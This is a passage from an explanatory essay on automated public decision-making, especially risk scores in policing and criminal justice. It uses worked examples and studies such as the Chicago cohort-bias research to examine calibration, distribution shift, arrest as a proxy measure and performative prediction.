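# Whether public decisions can be fully automated when behaviour and policy change, in policing and criminal justice and in other public services

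## What full automation of a public decision means

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as traffic fines, benefit payments, tax assessments and release from custody before trial. Public agencies began using computers for parts of this work in the 1960s, and in some services software now handles most cases from the first record to the final letter. Police forces, courts and prisons also use software, often to predict where burglaries will happen next or how likely a person is to offend again. An official then acts on the prediction. These predictions are based on past records, but behaviour, policing and law keep changing. Whether officials could still leave these decisions entirely to machines depends on what "entirely" means, which two cases help to clarify.

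In the first, a driver in the Netherlands passes a speed camera 15 kilometres an hour too fast. The camera photographs the number plate, police clerks load the data into a network, and the computers of a central collection agency turn the record into a fine and send it out "without any human intervention required" (Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). The amount is the same whatever the circumstances. Dutch authorities still work this way on a very large scale, and in 2024 they issued 7,913,692 fines under the same act, including 5,969,817 for speeding (Government of the Netherlands, *Number of traffic fines down half a million in 2024*, 2025). In 2023, only 7.3% of the fines followed a police stop (Government of the Netherlands, *Number of minor traffic offences back to ‘pre-COVID-19' era*, 2024). However, according to the official evaluation of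 the act, officers still formally impose the fines, even though machines detect most of the offences (de Wilde and Nauta, *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, 2025).

The second case comes from New Mexico, where a judge decides whether a person charged with a felony goes home before trial or waits in jail. The judge has a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses the defendant's characteristics and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed court date and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the tool on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts. They recommended that courts keep using it as one component of a decision that remains the judge's.

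### Three jobs and two senses

Deciding the case is only one of the jobs that people do around such a system, and calling the fine automated and the detention decision human describes only that job. People also have to keep the system valid, by checking that its outputs still fit the cases it handles and repairing it when they do not. And they have to set its aims and thresholds: what it is for, which outcome it should count, and what score or speed triggers action against a person. In principle, software could take over any one of these jobs and leave people the rest.

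Bovens and Zouridis found three groups of staff in agencies that no longer had case managers. System designers and legal specialists build and change the system, managers control production, and a third group answers the public and handles complaints and objections. Only the staff who handle complaints see individual cases, and only after a citizen has objected. These groups do not correspond exactly to the three jobs. When designers of the Dutch student-grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, they in effect decided what the rules meant, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, conclude that discretion in such agencies has moved from case managers to programmers and data analysts, but they do not make this claim about police forces or courts.

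Full automation has a narrow and a wide sense, depending on which of these jobs it covers. In the narrow sense, no person takes a meaningful part in deciding the individual case. In the wide sense, there is also no person who monitors or repairs the system or sets its aims and thresholds. The Dutch camera fine is almost fully automated in the narrow sense but far from it in the wide sense, because people still set the policy. Legislators have amended the traffic-fine act more than 80 times since 1990, by de Wilde and Nauta's count, and parliament has pressed for lower fines, which the government has declined in order to protect its budget.

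Much of the literature covers only the first job. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) that researchers often sort systems by whether they offer suggestions, take over part of a human judgement, or replace it. Under that scheme, a camera-fine system that people maintain and one that nobody maintains would fall into the same category.

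The narrow sense also leans heavily on the word "meaningful". The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework for US agencies, defines meaningful human oversight as review by someone who has the relevant information, enough time, training and the authority to override, and who documents the decision and answers for it. By the early 1980s, Bovens and Zouridis write, Dutch student-grant officers were still formally responsible for each award but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. They would fail the Council's test. The Dutch parking cars that scan number plates are harder to place. An enforcement officer does check the images, but the images are snapshots, and the Dutch privacy regulator objects, NL Times reported, that the scanning car cannot tell a parked car from one that has stopped to unload. The officer takes part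 without the fact that matters. (The law has its own tests for a "solely automated" decision. A Dutch appeal court has held that the traffic-fine act does not allow automatic fines that leave no room for special circumstances, a ruling about which Kooiman (2016), in *Vragen van het lid Kooiman (SP)*, questioned the responsible minister in parliament.)

### What police, courts and prisons use

Most software now used in criminal justice formally leaves a person to decide the case, but how much that person decides varies considerably.

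Place prediction, or hotspot mapping, uses records of past crime to forecast where more will occur, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, presented it to 30 community representatives, police officers and academics in the UK as one of 13 uses of AI in policing. They note that evaluations of PredPol, a well-known commercial product, have not shown that it prevents crime. The software picks the place, but officers still choose whom to stop there. Zouridis and colleagues think more of the decision has shifted to the software than this suggests, because a forecast that directs patrols also shapes how officers work.

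Risk scores turn up at nearly every stage. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of UK tools some of which may since have gone out of use, describes several:

- Kent Police used a tool called EBIT on minor assaults and public order offences. After a user answered eight questions, it recommended further investigation, closure pending new evidence, or a supervisor's review.
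- Durham police used HART, which sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Those at medium risk could complete a four-month programme in place of prosecution.
- Probation staff put reoffending scores into the reports that courts read before sentencing.
- Prison staff received a suggested security category for each prisoner from a digital service, and could change it.

In each of these cases, staff could depart from the output, and the agency had decided what the output was for. This did not reassure participants at the 2026 workshop, where all four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable. Jorgensen and colleagues report that participants objected more to the premise of such scoring than to how it was done. Three of five groups also called AI advice on whether to continue an investigation unacceptable.

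Control rooms are at an earlier stage of automation. UK police forces have ranked incidents with THRIVE, a list of considerations such as threat, harm and vulnerability that staff work through by hand. The Montgomery County police in Maryland are exploring AI for non-emergency calls, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Workshop participants in the UK also considered software that transcribes and translates calls. With that software, a person still ranks the calls.

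Face matching and number-plate matching compare what a camera records with a list of wanted people or vehicles. The software proposes a match and an officer decides what to do, while the force decides who goes on the list and how close a match must be to raise an alert. Automated report drafting is newer. Mark43, which serves more than 300 public safety agencies, sells a tool that drafts an officer's report from dispatch records and body-camera footage, and it told reporters that dozens of agencies are using, testing or evaluating its AI features. Vendors and some police agencies stress that officers must review and approve the output. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson is uneasy about where this leads, because he expects investigators to ask a system for the most likely suspect and then work backwards from its answer. People would still do the checking, but they would be checking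 a suspect the system had chosen.

Courts use less automation, but they do use some. *Justitia ex machina* reports on an AI system that the researchers helped to build for processing traffic-violation appeals at a Dutch court. This matters because an appeal is the first time a person reviews a camera fine.

In these accounts, agencies, vendors and outside researchers choose a tool's purpose and decide whether it is out of date, where anyone does. None of the accounts describes a tool that does either automatically.

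### How a risk score works, with ten defendants

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool, simple or machine-learned, that estimates the chance of an outcome such as rearrest or a missed court date. Its developers start with training data, which are past cases where they know both the facts at the time of the decision and what happened afterwards. The PSA's developers, for example, used about 750,000 cases from some 300 US jurisdictions. Developers look for facts that correlated with the outcome and give each a weight. To score a new defendant, the tool adds up the weights that apply.

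A score has no effect until someone decides what action follows from it. The threshold is the score at which that action changes, for example to closer supervision or detention. Choosing a threshold means weighing two kinds of error, because a lower one catches more people who would have failed to appear in court and also more who would have appeared. In New Mexico, the grids that convert PSA scores into recommended conditions differ between districts, so two people with the same scores may get different recommendations.

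A good score is well calibrated and ranks people accurately, but a score can easily do one without the other. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates, so about 30% of people scored at 30% should have the outcome. AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that the tool scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

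Suppose a tool estimates the chance that each of ten defendants will miss their trial date, and a court then releases all ten. Half of the people in the tool's training data missed theirs. The court began sending text message reminders after that data was collected, and only two of the ten defendants fail to appear.

| Defendant | Score | Missed court? | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
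| A | 80% | yes | 32% |
| B | 70% | no | 28% |
| C | 65% | yes | 26% |
| D | 60% | no | 24% |
| E | 55% | no | 22% |
| F | 50% | no | 20% |
| G | 45% | no | 18% |
| H | 35% | no | 14% |
| I | 25% | no | 10% |
| J | 15% | no | 6% |

To find the AUC, pair each of the two who missed court with each of the eight who came, which makes 16 pairs. A outscores all eight. C outscores seven and loses only to B. The tool therefore gets 15 pairs out of 16 right, an AUC of 0.94, which would be superb in practice. Yet its scores add up to 500%, a forecast of five missed dates, and there were two. The ranking is excellent and the calibration is badly off. (Ten people are far too few to judge calibration in earnest; they only make the sums short.)

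If the court supervises everyone at 50% or above, it supervises six people, four of whom would have come anyway. Recalibration adjusts scores to match current outcome rates without rebuilding the model. Here, that means multiplying every score by 0.4. The scores then add up to two missed dates, and the AUC stays the same because the order has not changed. But nobody now reaches 50%, so under the old threshold the court would supervise no one. With a new threshold of 25%, it would supervise A, B and C. The data cannot settle whether it is right to supervise B in order to reach C.

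Conversely, a tool can have perfect overall calibration and still be no help in telling defendants apart. If it gave all ten defendants a score of 20%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Real instruments have AUCs well below 0.94. Severson and colleagues cite a study in Bernalillo County, the first in New Mexico to use the PSA, which found AUCs of 0.64 for missed court dates, 0.64 for new criminal activity and 0.57 for the violence flag. A Kentucky study found 0.67 to 0.70. In the two districts that Severson and colleagues studied themselves, 90% of released defendants in the lowest risk category appeared in court, but so did 48.5% of those in the highest. Policy Research Associates conclude that most pretrial instruments "accurately predict" misconduct and that none does much better than the rest. These figures give a sense of how accurate such instruments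 usually are in practice.

### The argument in four premises

The case against full automation can now take a definite form.

1. A predictive system is valid only while inputs and outcomes stay related as they were in its data.
2. In policing and justice this relation changes, through people's behaviour, through the system's own effects and through policy.
3. The system cannot detect and repair all such change from its own data.
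4. Detection and repair need judgements that people must make.

If all four hold, nobody can fully automate these decisions in the wide sense and keep them valid.

Premise 1 applies to systems that predict. A speed camera instead applies a rule that people wrote, and Rystrøm and colleagues accordingly class hand-coded systems separately from those that learn from data. For a learned system, any difference between the data it learned from and the cases it is now applied to is a distribution shift, and a change over time in how the inputs relate to the outcome is concept drift. The premise is best read as a matter of degree, and relative to a use. After the text messages, the invented court could still rely on its tool to decide which defendants to telephone first, but no longer to predict how many would fail to appear.

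The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. In support of it, Jorgensen and colleagues cite research on feedback loops, in which hotspot tools send more patrols to areas that police already watch closely. They also note that an offence is more likely to reach police records for some groups than for others. Severson and colleagues add that prosecutors' choices about charges and dismissals can shape the outcomes that a pretrial tool predicts. However, a second study in Bernalillo County found that the tool there still ranked people about as well as before. It used court data up to June 2023, three years beyond the first study, and its AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 were similar to the earlier ones. The second study also found that failure rates had changed and that some age-related factors had almost no predictive power left, neither of which was visible from the AUC alone.

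The system's own data does reveal some of these changes. For example, a program can compare this year's defendants with last year's and raise an alarm when the mix shifts. But the data does not reveal all of them, which is why premise 3 includes the word "all", and the New Mexico study shows the reasons. Severson and colleagues could observe outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, since a person in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Outcomes also arrive late, often months after the decision (label delay). Records can also be wrong. The researchers cut 53,268 potential cases to 10,872, mainly because they did not trust the jail booking and release data from the other districts, and they checked reported outcomes by hand against jail records. A system that retrained itself on the whole database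 would have learned from the bad records too.

Premise 4 is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because "must" has two readings. The first is that people must make these judgements because software cannot make them well enough. For example, it cannot determine whether a fall in arrests means less crime or fewer patrols. This is a claim about present capability, so it could stop being true. The Council on Criminal Justice lists among its open questions how agencies should prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive work. The second reading is that people must make the judgements because they are choices about whom to burden and for what purpose, and someone must answer for them. Better software would not weaken this reading. The Council's recommendations are broadly consistent with it. They call for yearly reassessment of any system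 that bears on liberty, by a team that includes legal experts, the people who use the system and representatives of the community, with a technical expert required only if the system is complex. Defenders of premise 4 should say which reading they mean. The capability reading is easier to test, but probably weaker in the long run.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out full automation only in the wide sense, which is less than people often take from it. Full automation in the narrow sense remains possible, since a court could in principle detain people on a score alone while a team of experts audited the score every month and moved the threshold when the score drifted. The Council would not allow this, because its screening questions treat any system that makes autonomous decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review as prohibited unless the agency can fix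 the problem. The four premises do not justify that prohibition, so it needs a separate reason. One possible reason is that individual cases contain facts that no input records. Before 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that this was no longer possible under the automated system, and monitoring or retraining would not have restored it.

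## When people's behaviour changes

A risk score can become less accurate even if no one changes it, because people's behaviour changes. Teenagers drink less, thieves turn to other targets, families move, and weights that fitted one decade's records fit the next decade's less well. Of the causes of change named in premise 2, behaviour is probably the one an agency controls least. Whether software can correct the score without human help depends on what has changed.

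### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

X stands for the facts that go into a tool, such as age and past arrests, and Y stands for the outcome, such as a new arrest within two years. P(X) is the mix of people the tool scores, P(Y) is the share of them who have the outcome, and P(Y given X) is the chance of the outcome for a person with particular facts. A risk score estimates P(Y given X).

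In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) does not. Suppose young people are leaving a town, so the people its police arrest are older than before. A 40-year-old with two past arrests is still as likely to be arrested again, but 40-year-olds make up a larger share of arrests. Developers can adjust for this without new outcome data. If 40-year-olds made up 10% of the training data and now make up 20% of cases, developers count each 40-year-old in the training data twice when they refit the model. The method fails only for kinds of people who were absent from the old data.

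In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X given Y) holds, so the outcome becomes rarer or more common but looks the same when it happens. For example, a tool might sort burglar-alarm calls by the number of sensors tripped and the time of night, flagging 80% of real break-ins and 10% of false alarms. When one call in five was real, the tool flagged 24% of calls (0.8 × 20% plus 0.1 × 80%). This year it flags 17%. If real break-ins and false alarms still trip the sensors in the same way, the share of real calls must have fallen to 10%. The police can work this out without visiting any addresses. They can also correct each score, because the odds of a real break-in have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9. A call that used to score 50% should now score about 31%.

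In concept drift, P(Y given X) itself changes. For example, the chance that a 19-year-old with one past arrest is arrested again falls from 40% to 25%, although the 19-year-olds who come in look the same on paper. The text messages in the invented court had this effect. Label shift also changes P(Y given X), but in one known pattern, which is why the odds calculation works. In general, no calculation on the inputs can detect concept drift, because the inputs may not have changed, so someone has to collect new outcomes.

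Police cannot tell from the inputs which kind of shift has happened. Suppose burglars learn to come in through the roof and trip fewer sensors, so that the alarm tool now flags only 45% of real break-ins. If the number of break-ins has not changed, the flagged share again falls to 17%, and police using the same calculation would wrongly conclude that break-ins had halved. To find out whether break-ins have fallen or the tool is missing more of them, an officer has to visit some of the addresses.

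### Two generations in Chicago

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from the same period as its training data. According to *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well neural networks perform as time passes, a model can do well on such a test and still fail on later data. It is better to train the model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one.

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, ran a test of this kind on 1,057 people. Their data come from a project that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children in Chicago neighbourhoods. Interviewers repeatedly visited the families at home over the years, and the researchers later matched the participants to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. They compared an older group, born between 1979 and 1988,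 with a younger group, born in the mid-1990s. The outcome was whether a person was arrested at least once between the ages of 17 and 24.

The researchers trained their models only on the older group. The simpler model was a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It used well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The fuller model used 35 features and the lasso, a method that shrinks weights to avoid fitting noise. The researchers then applied both models, unchanged, to the younger group.

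| | Simpler model, older group | Simpler model, younger group | Fuller model, older group | Fuller model, younger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| AUC | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.730 | 0.712 |

The calibration slope is the slope of a straight line through zero, fitted to predicted and actual arrests. A slope of 1 means that the two match on average. The simpler model's slope of 0.53 means that a predicted arrest rate of 40% corresponds to an actual rate of about 21% (0.40 × 0.53), so the model overpredicted arrest by about 89% (1/0.53 = 1.89). The fuller model overpredicted by about 56%. Two other methods, ridge regression and random forests, gave similar results.

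Imagine an agency that steps in when a young person's predicted risk reaches 30%, because it has judged that a risk of that size justifies the intrusion. Among people born in the mid-1990s, the simpler model's 30% threshold catches people whose chance of arrest is about 16%. To go on catching only those at 30% or above, the agency would have to move the threshold to about 57%. If it leaves the threshold alone, its policy has become almost twice as strict and nobody has decided that it should. (A single slope is an average, so the error at any particular score may be larger or smaller.)

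Montana and colleagues call this cohort bias, the systematic error that comes from applying a tool built on one birth cohort to people born later. It is separate from racial bias. The researchers repeated the analysis for Black participants, Latino participants, and White participants combined with a small number of others. Among older participants, the slopes were close to 1 in all three groups. Among younger participants, the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 with the simpler model and from 0.56 to 0.70 with the fuller one, so the models overstated risk in every group. The researchers still expect the effects to differ by race, because an inflated score can lead to detention or a longer sentence, and these already fall unequally across racial groups.

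The evidence points to concept drift, which an agency cannot correct without new outcomes, rather than covariate shift. If the younger children had merely grown up in richer or calmer homes, new inputs would have been enough to correct the models. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had already sorted the same participants by arrest history into low, medium and high groups. Members of the older cohorts had about three times the odds of being in the medium group rather than the low one, and more than four times after controlling for self-control, welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation. The cohorts' measured backgrounds therefore do not explain the gap and may have hidden part of it. Montana and colleagues also tried adding census data on the participants' neighbourhoods at three ages, and the bias remained.

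Sampson (2026), who co-wrote the study, reports in *Marked by Time*, a book about the same cohorts, that people born in the 1980s who had high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s who had low self-control. Self-control still predicted arrest within each generation, and its weight in the simpler model hardly differed between the two groups (0.30 and 0.33). But the risk of arrest at a given level of self-control was lower for the later generation.

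### Whether only the ranking matters

A defender of risk scores can reply that agencies mostly use them to rank people. A probation service with 50 places on a treatment programme needs to know which 50 people are most likely to reoffend, and it makes no difference whether the scores run from 10% to 40% or from 20% to 80%. The table gives this reply some support, since the fuller model's AUC fell by only 0.018, a small loss over such a long period.

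The reply applies to fewer decisions than it seems to. Detention before trial has no fixed number of places, at least in principle, and a judge should not fill the jail with the riskiest quarter of defendants if those defendants are not very risky. Montana and colleagues make the point with medicine, where doctors consider withdrawing life support because a patient's chance of survival is very low, not because other patients' chances are better. The seriousness of a mistaken detention also depends on how likely the person really was to do harm.

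The ranking also changed, though by how much is less certain. Montana and colleagues scored the younger group with two models, one trained on the older group and one trained on the younger group itself, and compared the highest-scoring quarter of people from each. Across eight versions of the analysis, the two lists shared 53% of their members on average, with a range from 44% to 64%. Chance alone would give 25%. When the researchers compared different methods within the older group, the overlap was between 65% and 98%, and they concluded that the change of cohort caused the lower overlap.

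That conclusion is probably too strong. The comparison within the older group changed the method but kept the same people in the training data, while the comparison between cohorts also changed the people. Two samples of a few hundred people will give somewhat different rankings even if society has not changed. A model with an AUC near 0.7 also ranks people only roughly, so two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree on who belongs in the top quarter. The 53% figure shows how much a person's place on the list can depend on which generation the training data came from, but it does not show that the older generation's list was much worse.

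Clearer evidence of a change in ranking comes from California and concerns age, one of the strongest known predictors of crime. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) analysed the state's arrest records from 1980 to 2020. For decades, 18-year-olds had higher arrest rates for violent felonies than people aged 25, 30 or 35. Their rate fell below that of 25-year-olds by 2012, 30-year-olds by 2014 and 35-year-olds by 2016. A tool that added points for youth based on the old pattern would now rank some age groups in the wrong order, at least for violent felonies in the general population. The same change may explain the finding in Bernalillo County that some age-related factors had lost nearly all their predictive power. PPIC concludes that agencies need to adjust their risk tools to the lower offending of younger generations.

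### Whether recalibration is enough

If the main problem is that the scores are too high, an agency could lower them. Multiplying the simpler model's scores by 0.53 would correct the younger group's average, and it costs far less than building a new model. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study from medicine, compares three such adjustments. An intercept correction, the mildest, moves everyone's log-odds up or down by the same amount. An intercept and slope correction also widens or narrows the differences between people. Isotonic regression, the most flexible, fits any curve that never turns downwards.

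Each version needs a local sample of people whose outcomes are already known. The medical study used samples of 100 and 500, and counted the attempt as a failure if everyone in the sample had the same outcome. If an outcome happens to 3% of people, about one in twenty random samples of 100 will contain no cases. Outcomes also take time to observe. People born in 1995 turned 25 in 2020, so an agency that waited for their complete outcomes could have corrected the Chicago models only as they left the age range the models cover. Pretrial and reoffending tools usually predict over shorter periods, so the wait is shorter, but the correction still comes from people the agency has already scored.

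The relation between risk factors and arrest also changed unevenly. Montana and colleagues fitted the simpler model to each group separately and compared the weights. The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, which on its own would cut the odds of arrest by about 60%, and a uniform correction can fix that. But other weights changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher one in the younger. The weight on having a single caregiver rose from 0.16 to 0.68. Family poverty mattered in the older group and had no clear effect in the younger, although the evidence for a change there is weaker. A uniform correction would therefore leave the scores right on average but too low for some kinds of people and too high for others. The researchers caution against reading much into any one weight, because which weights shift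 depends on which features are in the model. They are confident only that the pattern as a whole was unstable.

Recalibration also leaves people in the same order, as it did with the ten defendants, so it cannot make a tool better at distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a proof for pretrial tools that standard recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the corresponding threshold. This ratio is the rate at which a tool flags people who go on to have the outcome, divided by the rate at which it flags people who do not.

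Suppose that 40 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for a violent offence before trial, which is within the paper's typical range of 2% to 5%. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 3 might flag 24 of those 40 and 192 of the other 960. Of the 216 people flagged, only one in nine would be arrested for violence. Recalibration can usefully replace a misleading "high risk" label with an accurate figure of 11%, but the same 216 people would still be flagged.

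Recalibration is therefore a sensible first repair. It would probably have removed most of the average error in the Chicago models, but some error would have remained, and the agency would first have needed data on new outcomes.

### What an arrest measures

New outcomes are only as good as the thing they record. Reoffending tools usually predict rearrest or reconviction, because these are on file and crimes that nobody reports are not. Leaving aside wrongful arrests, the chance that a person is arrested is the chance that the person offends multiplied by the chance that the police make an arrest if so:

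P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest given offence)

Suppose that 40% of a group of young men offend and the police arrest half of those who do, so 20% of the group are arrested. Ten years later, only 10% of a similar group are arrested. Offending may have fallen to 20%, or it may still be 40% with the police arresting only a quarter of offenders. Smaller falls in both, with 28% offending and 35% of those arrested, would give almost the same result. In every case, an agency that recalibrates on arrests will halve its scores. The new scores will be right as forecasts of arrest, but they will be right as estimates of offending only if the fall in arrests came entirely from a change in behaviour.

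In Chicago, both behaviour and enforcement changed. In an essay for Vital City, a New York policy journal, Sampson writes that drug arrests in the city fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and disorder arrests by nearly 100%. Disorder itself is unlikely to have fallen that much. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same participants that attributed about half the gap between the cohorts to behaviour and half to enforcement. They also repeated their own test without drug arrests, where police have the most discretion, and found nearly the same bias. Reduced drug policing therefore does not fully explain the bias, although the data still included other discretionary arrests.

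Arrests for violent felonies are a better guide to behaviour. PPIC chose them because police have less discretion over them and California's reforms had not directly targeted these crimes. Among people aged 18 to 22, the rate of these arrests fell from 1,712 per 100,000 in 1994 to 840 in 2019. Sampson adds that the younger Chicago cohort was less likely to witness gun violence or to use guns as adults. Young people's behaviour did change, but arrest records alone would not have shown by how much.

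The mixture cannot be sorted out once and for all, because it varies by place and year. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that the gap between recorded and actual crime can widen with local conditions such as police resources. It adds that field studies of risk tools rarely discuss such distortions.

More data can even make matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines models that predict a stand-in for the outcome people care about. A person's address may have little to do with whether he offends but a lot to do with whether police are nearby when he does. Leaving the address out would then make the model worse at predicting arrest but better at predicting crime. A system that automatically retrained on arrests, and was evaluated by arrests, would put the address back in, and its measured performance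 would improve. Patrols that follow the predictions distort the data further. Someone has to know what the records leave out to see the mistake, which is one of the better arguments for premise 3.

### From the general population to people already convicted

The Chicago participants were a sample of the general population, and police never arrested most of them. But courts and prisons use risk tools on people who have already been arrested or convicted. The fall in arrests could have come entirely from young people who never started offending, while those who did start reoffended as often as earlier offenders had. In that case, a tool that predicts reoffending might have stayed accurate.

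Evidence from California gives some support for this. PPIC found that the decline among younger generations came from fewer people being arrested for violent felonies. Those who were arrested had about 5% more offences in a year than people arrested in earlier decades, and this increase occurred in every generation. If the same is true of people on probation, an old reoffending tool might now predict too little reoffending.

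The Chicago data suggest otherwise. Neil and colleagues found that nearly a third of the difference in arrest rates between the cohorts at ages 17 to 24 came from differences within their groups, overwhelmingly within the small group with the most arrests. So even frequent offenders had fewer arrests in the younger generation. Montana and colleagues also found cohort bias among high-risk participants, including people with very low self-control and the quarter with the highest predicted risk. When they added arrests at 17 or 18 to the inputs and predicted arrest from 19 to 24, the slopes on the younger group improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but the models still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%. The bias also persisted when the models used five years of arrest history to predict only the next three, which is closer to what real tools do.

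Criminal history seems to reduce the problem without removing it. One reason may be that a person's criminal record also depends on police practice at the time. When police make a tenth as many drug arrests as they used to, two drug arrests probably distinguish a person more than they once did, but a tool built before the drop still gives them the same points.

This evidence is only indirect for people already convicted, and tests of real tools are limited. The second Bernalillo County study found AUCs similar to those in the first, and the AUC of PATTERN, the reoffending tool of the US federal prisons, has also stayed stable. These results suggest that tools can continue to rank defendants and prisoners well for some years. However, an AUC does not measure calibration, so neither result rules out the kind of error that was largest in Chicago. *Man and machine* finds the evidence too weak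 to establish with confidence how instruments would perform outside the original study's setting. Montana and colleagues say that testing on people with arrest or conviction records is an important next step. Until someone has tested a particular tool this way, its users should trust its percentages less than its ranking.

Agencies have been slow to check their tools. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency estimated the risk that defendants would miss court with a tool that it developed in 2003 and did not update until 2020. The widest age gap between the two Chicago groups is also 17 years, but the tool predicted missed court dates rather than arrests, so the Chicago slopes don't measure the size of its errors. Montana and colleagues report that gaps of ten or even more than 15 years between updates are common, and Sampson suspects that places with less money do worse than New York.

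The Chicago researchers say the most straightforward remedy is to update tools more often, although they do not know how often is enough. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight in the training data and looking for measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation. A program could do the weighting, but it would always lag behind a turning point, such as when many of the declines in arrests flattened or reversed. Finding the right social measures requires research, which Sampson considers unavoidable because he thinks updating alone will not be enough.

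Updating a model can also disadvantage the people it scores. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) considers RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to periodically reassess prisoners. If a new model replaces the old one between two assessments and gives less weight to what a prisoner has worked to change, his score may not show his progress.

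None of this justifies leaving the estimates to judges. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) stress that people in the justice system are also inconsistent and make mistakes. Montana and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have cohort bias too, and they leave open how well police, prosecutors and judges notice changes around them. Sampson is pessimistic, and believes that memories of past crime waves still drive policy. An auditor can at least compare a tool's written scores with later arrests, which is usually impossible with a judge's private estimates.

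## When predictions change the outcomes they predict

A score can change the outcome it predicts, whereas Chicago's teenagers would have changed even if nobody had scored them. A probation service that rates a man as high risk may supervise him closely, and if the supervision keeps him from reoffending, the forecast turns out wrong because officials acted on it. A bank that rates a borrower as high risk may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call the first kind of forecast self-negating and the second self-fulfilling.

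Both are examples of performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalised the idea. Developers normally assume that their cases come from one fixed distribution, D. In the performative setting, the distribution depends on the model in use, so the paper writes it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, such as its weights. A model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), the cases that arise once officials act on its predictions. A model that does well on old records may do badly on these cases.

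### How a score can be accurate and hide the risk

Suppose a probation service gives the same score to everyone with a certain record, and supervises people more closely the higher their score. Without supervision, 30% of this group would offend within a year. Supervision lowers that figure by half the score:

share who offend = 0.30 − 0.5 × score

The service trained its first model before it supervised anyone, so the first score is 30%. Each year it retrains the model on the previous year's outcomes.

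| Year | Score in use | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 20.6% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

In the first year the score is twice the actual rate of offending. The service lowers the score and supervises less, so offending goes up. The swings get smaller each year, and the score settles at 20%, which matches the share of people who then offend. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

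An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would find nothing wrong, but the 20% is the risk under supervision, and the 30% risk without it no longer appears in the service's current data. If a new manager decided that a 20% risk did not justify the expense and ended supervision, offending would return to 30%. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) treats the risk without the system as a separate target, and points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case where no model is used.

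A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest error. The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that this risk can never exceed a stable model's. If the service measures error as the squared difference between score and outcome, its optimal score is 27.5%. That score brings more supervision, so only 16.25% offend, and the average squared error is 0.149, against 0.160 for the stable score. The optimal score overstates the risk by about 11 points but still has the lower error, because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer people offend. The stable model is better for a service that wants its percentages to be true. Neither model shows how much supervision is worth paying for.

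### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, and that it reaches a single stable model, if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to shift, and how far, to turn one into the other. The other two terms describe the loss, which is the penalty for the model's errors. Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, so a steep-sided bowl has a high γ and a flat-bottomed one has a γ of zero. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Informally, retraining converges if people react weakly to the model and the loss has a clear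 minimum and no abrupt changes in slope.

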